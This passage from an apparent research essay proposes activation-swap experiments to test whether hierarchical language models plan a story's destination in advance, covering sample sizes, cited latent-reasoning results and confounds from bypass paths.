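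The plan account also predicts that the words before the destination is named will prepare for it. To test this, one could remove the first mention of the mountains, hide the beginning of the story and have an unmodified model fill the gap. If the model chose the mountains more often when given text generated after the swap than when given ordinary text from story A, the words between the beginning and the gap had adapted to the new destination.

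Repeating the swap at several boundaries would be best, because a test at only one could miss an effect that lasts a short time. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) reports such an effect in models that reason through a series of internal vectors before they answer. The study paired problems with the same final input but different intermediate results, and swapped one vector at a time. At the first three positions, the swap produced the other problem's answer in 90%, 80% and 72% of cases. Three positions later, it did so in only 0.5%.

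Detecting small effects also requires many samples. An experimenter would need roughly 1,000 continuations in each condition for an 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of 8% from one of 5%. These should come from many different pairs of stories, since Ma and Rui's success rates at the best layer ranged from 40% to 90% across only five pairs. Existing Block Transformers may also be too small to write coherent stories. If so, an experimenter could instead compare the probabilities they assign to fixed continuations about snow and about the beach.

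The test is harder to interpret in models with a bypass, such as the Byte Latent Transformer of Pagnoni and colleagues. If the experimenter replaces only the coarse model's vectors, the bypass may still supply information from story A and hide part of the effect.
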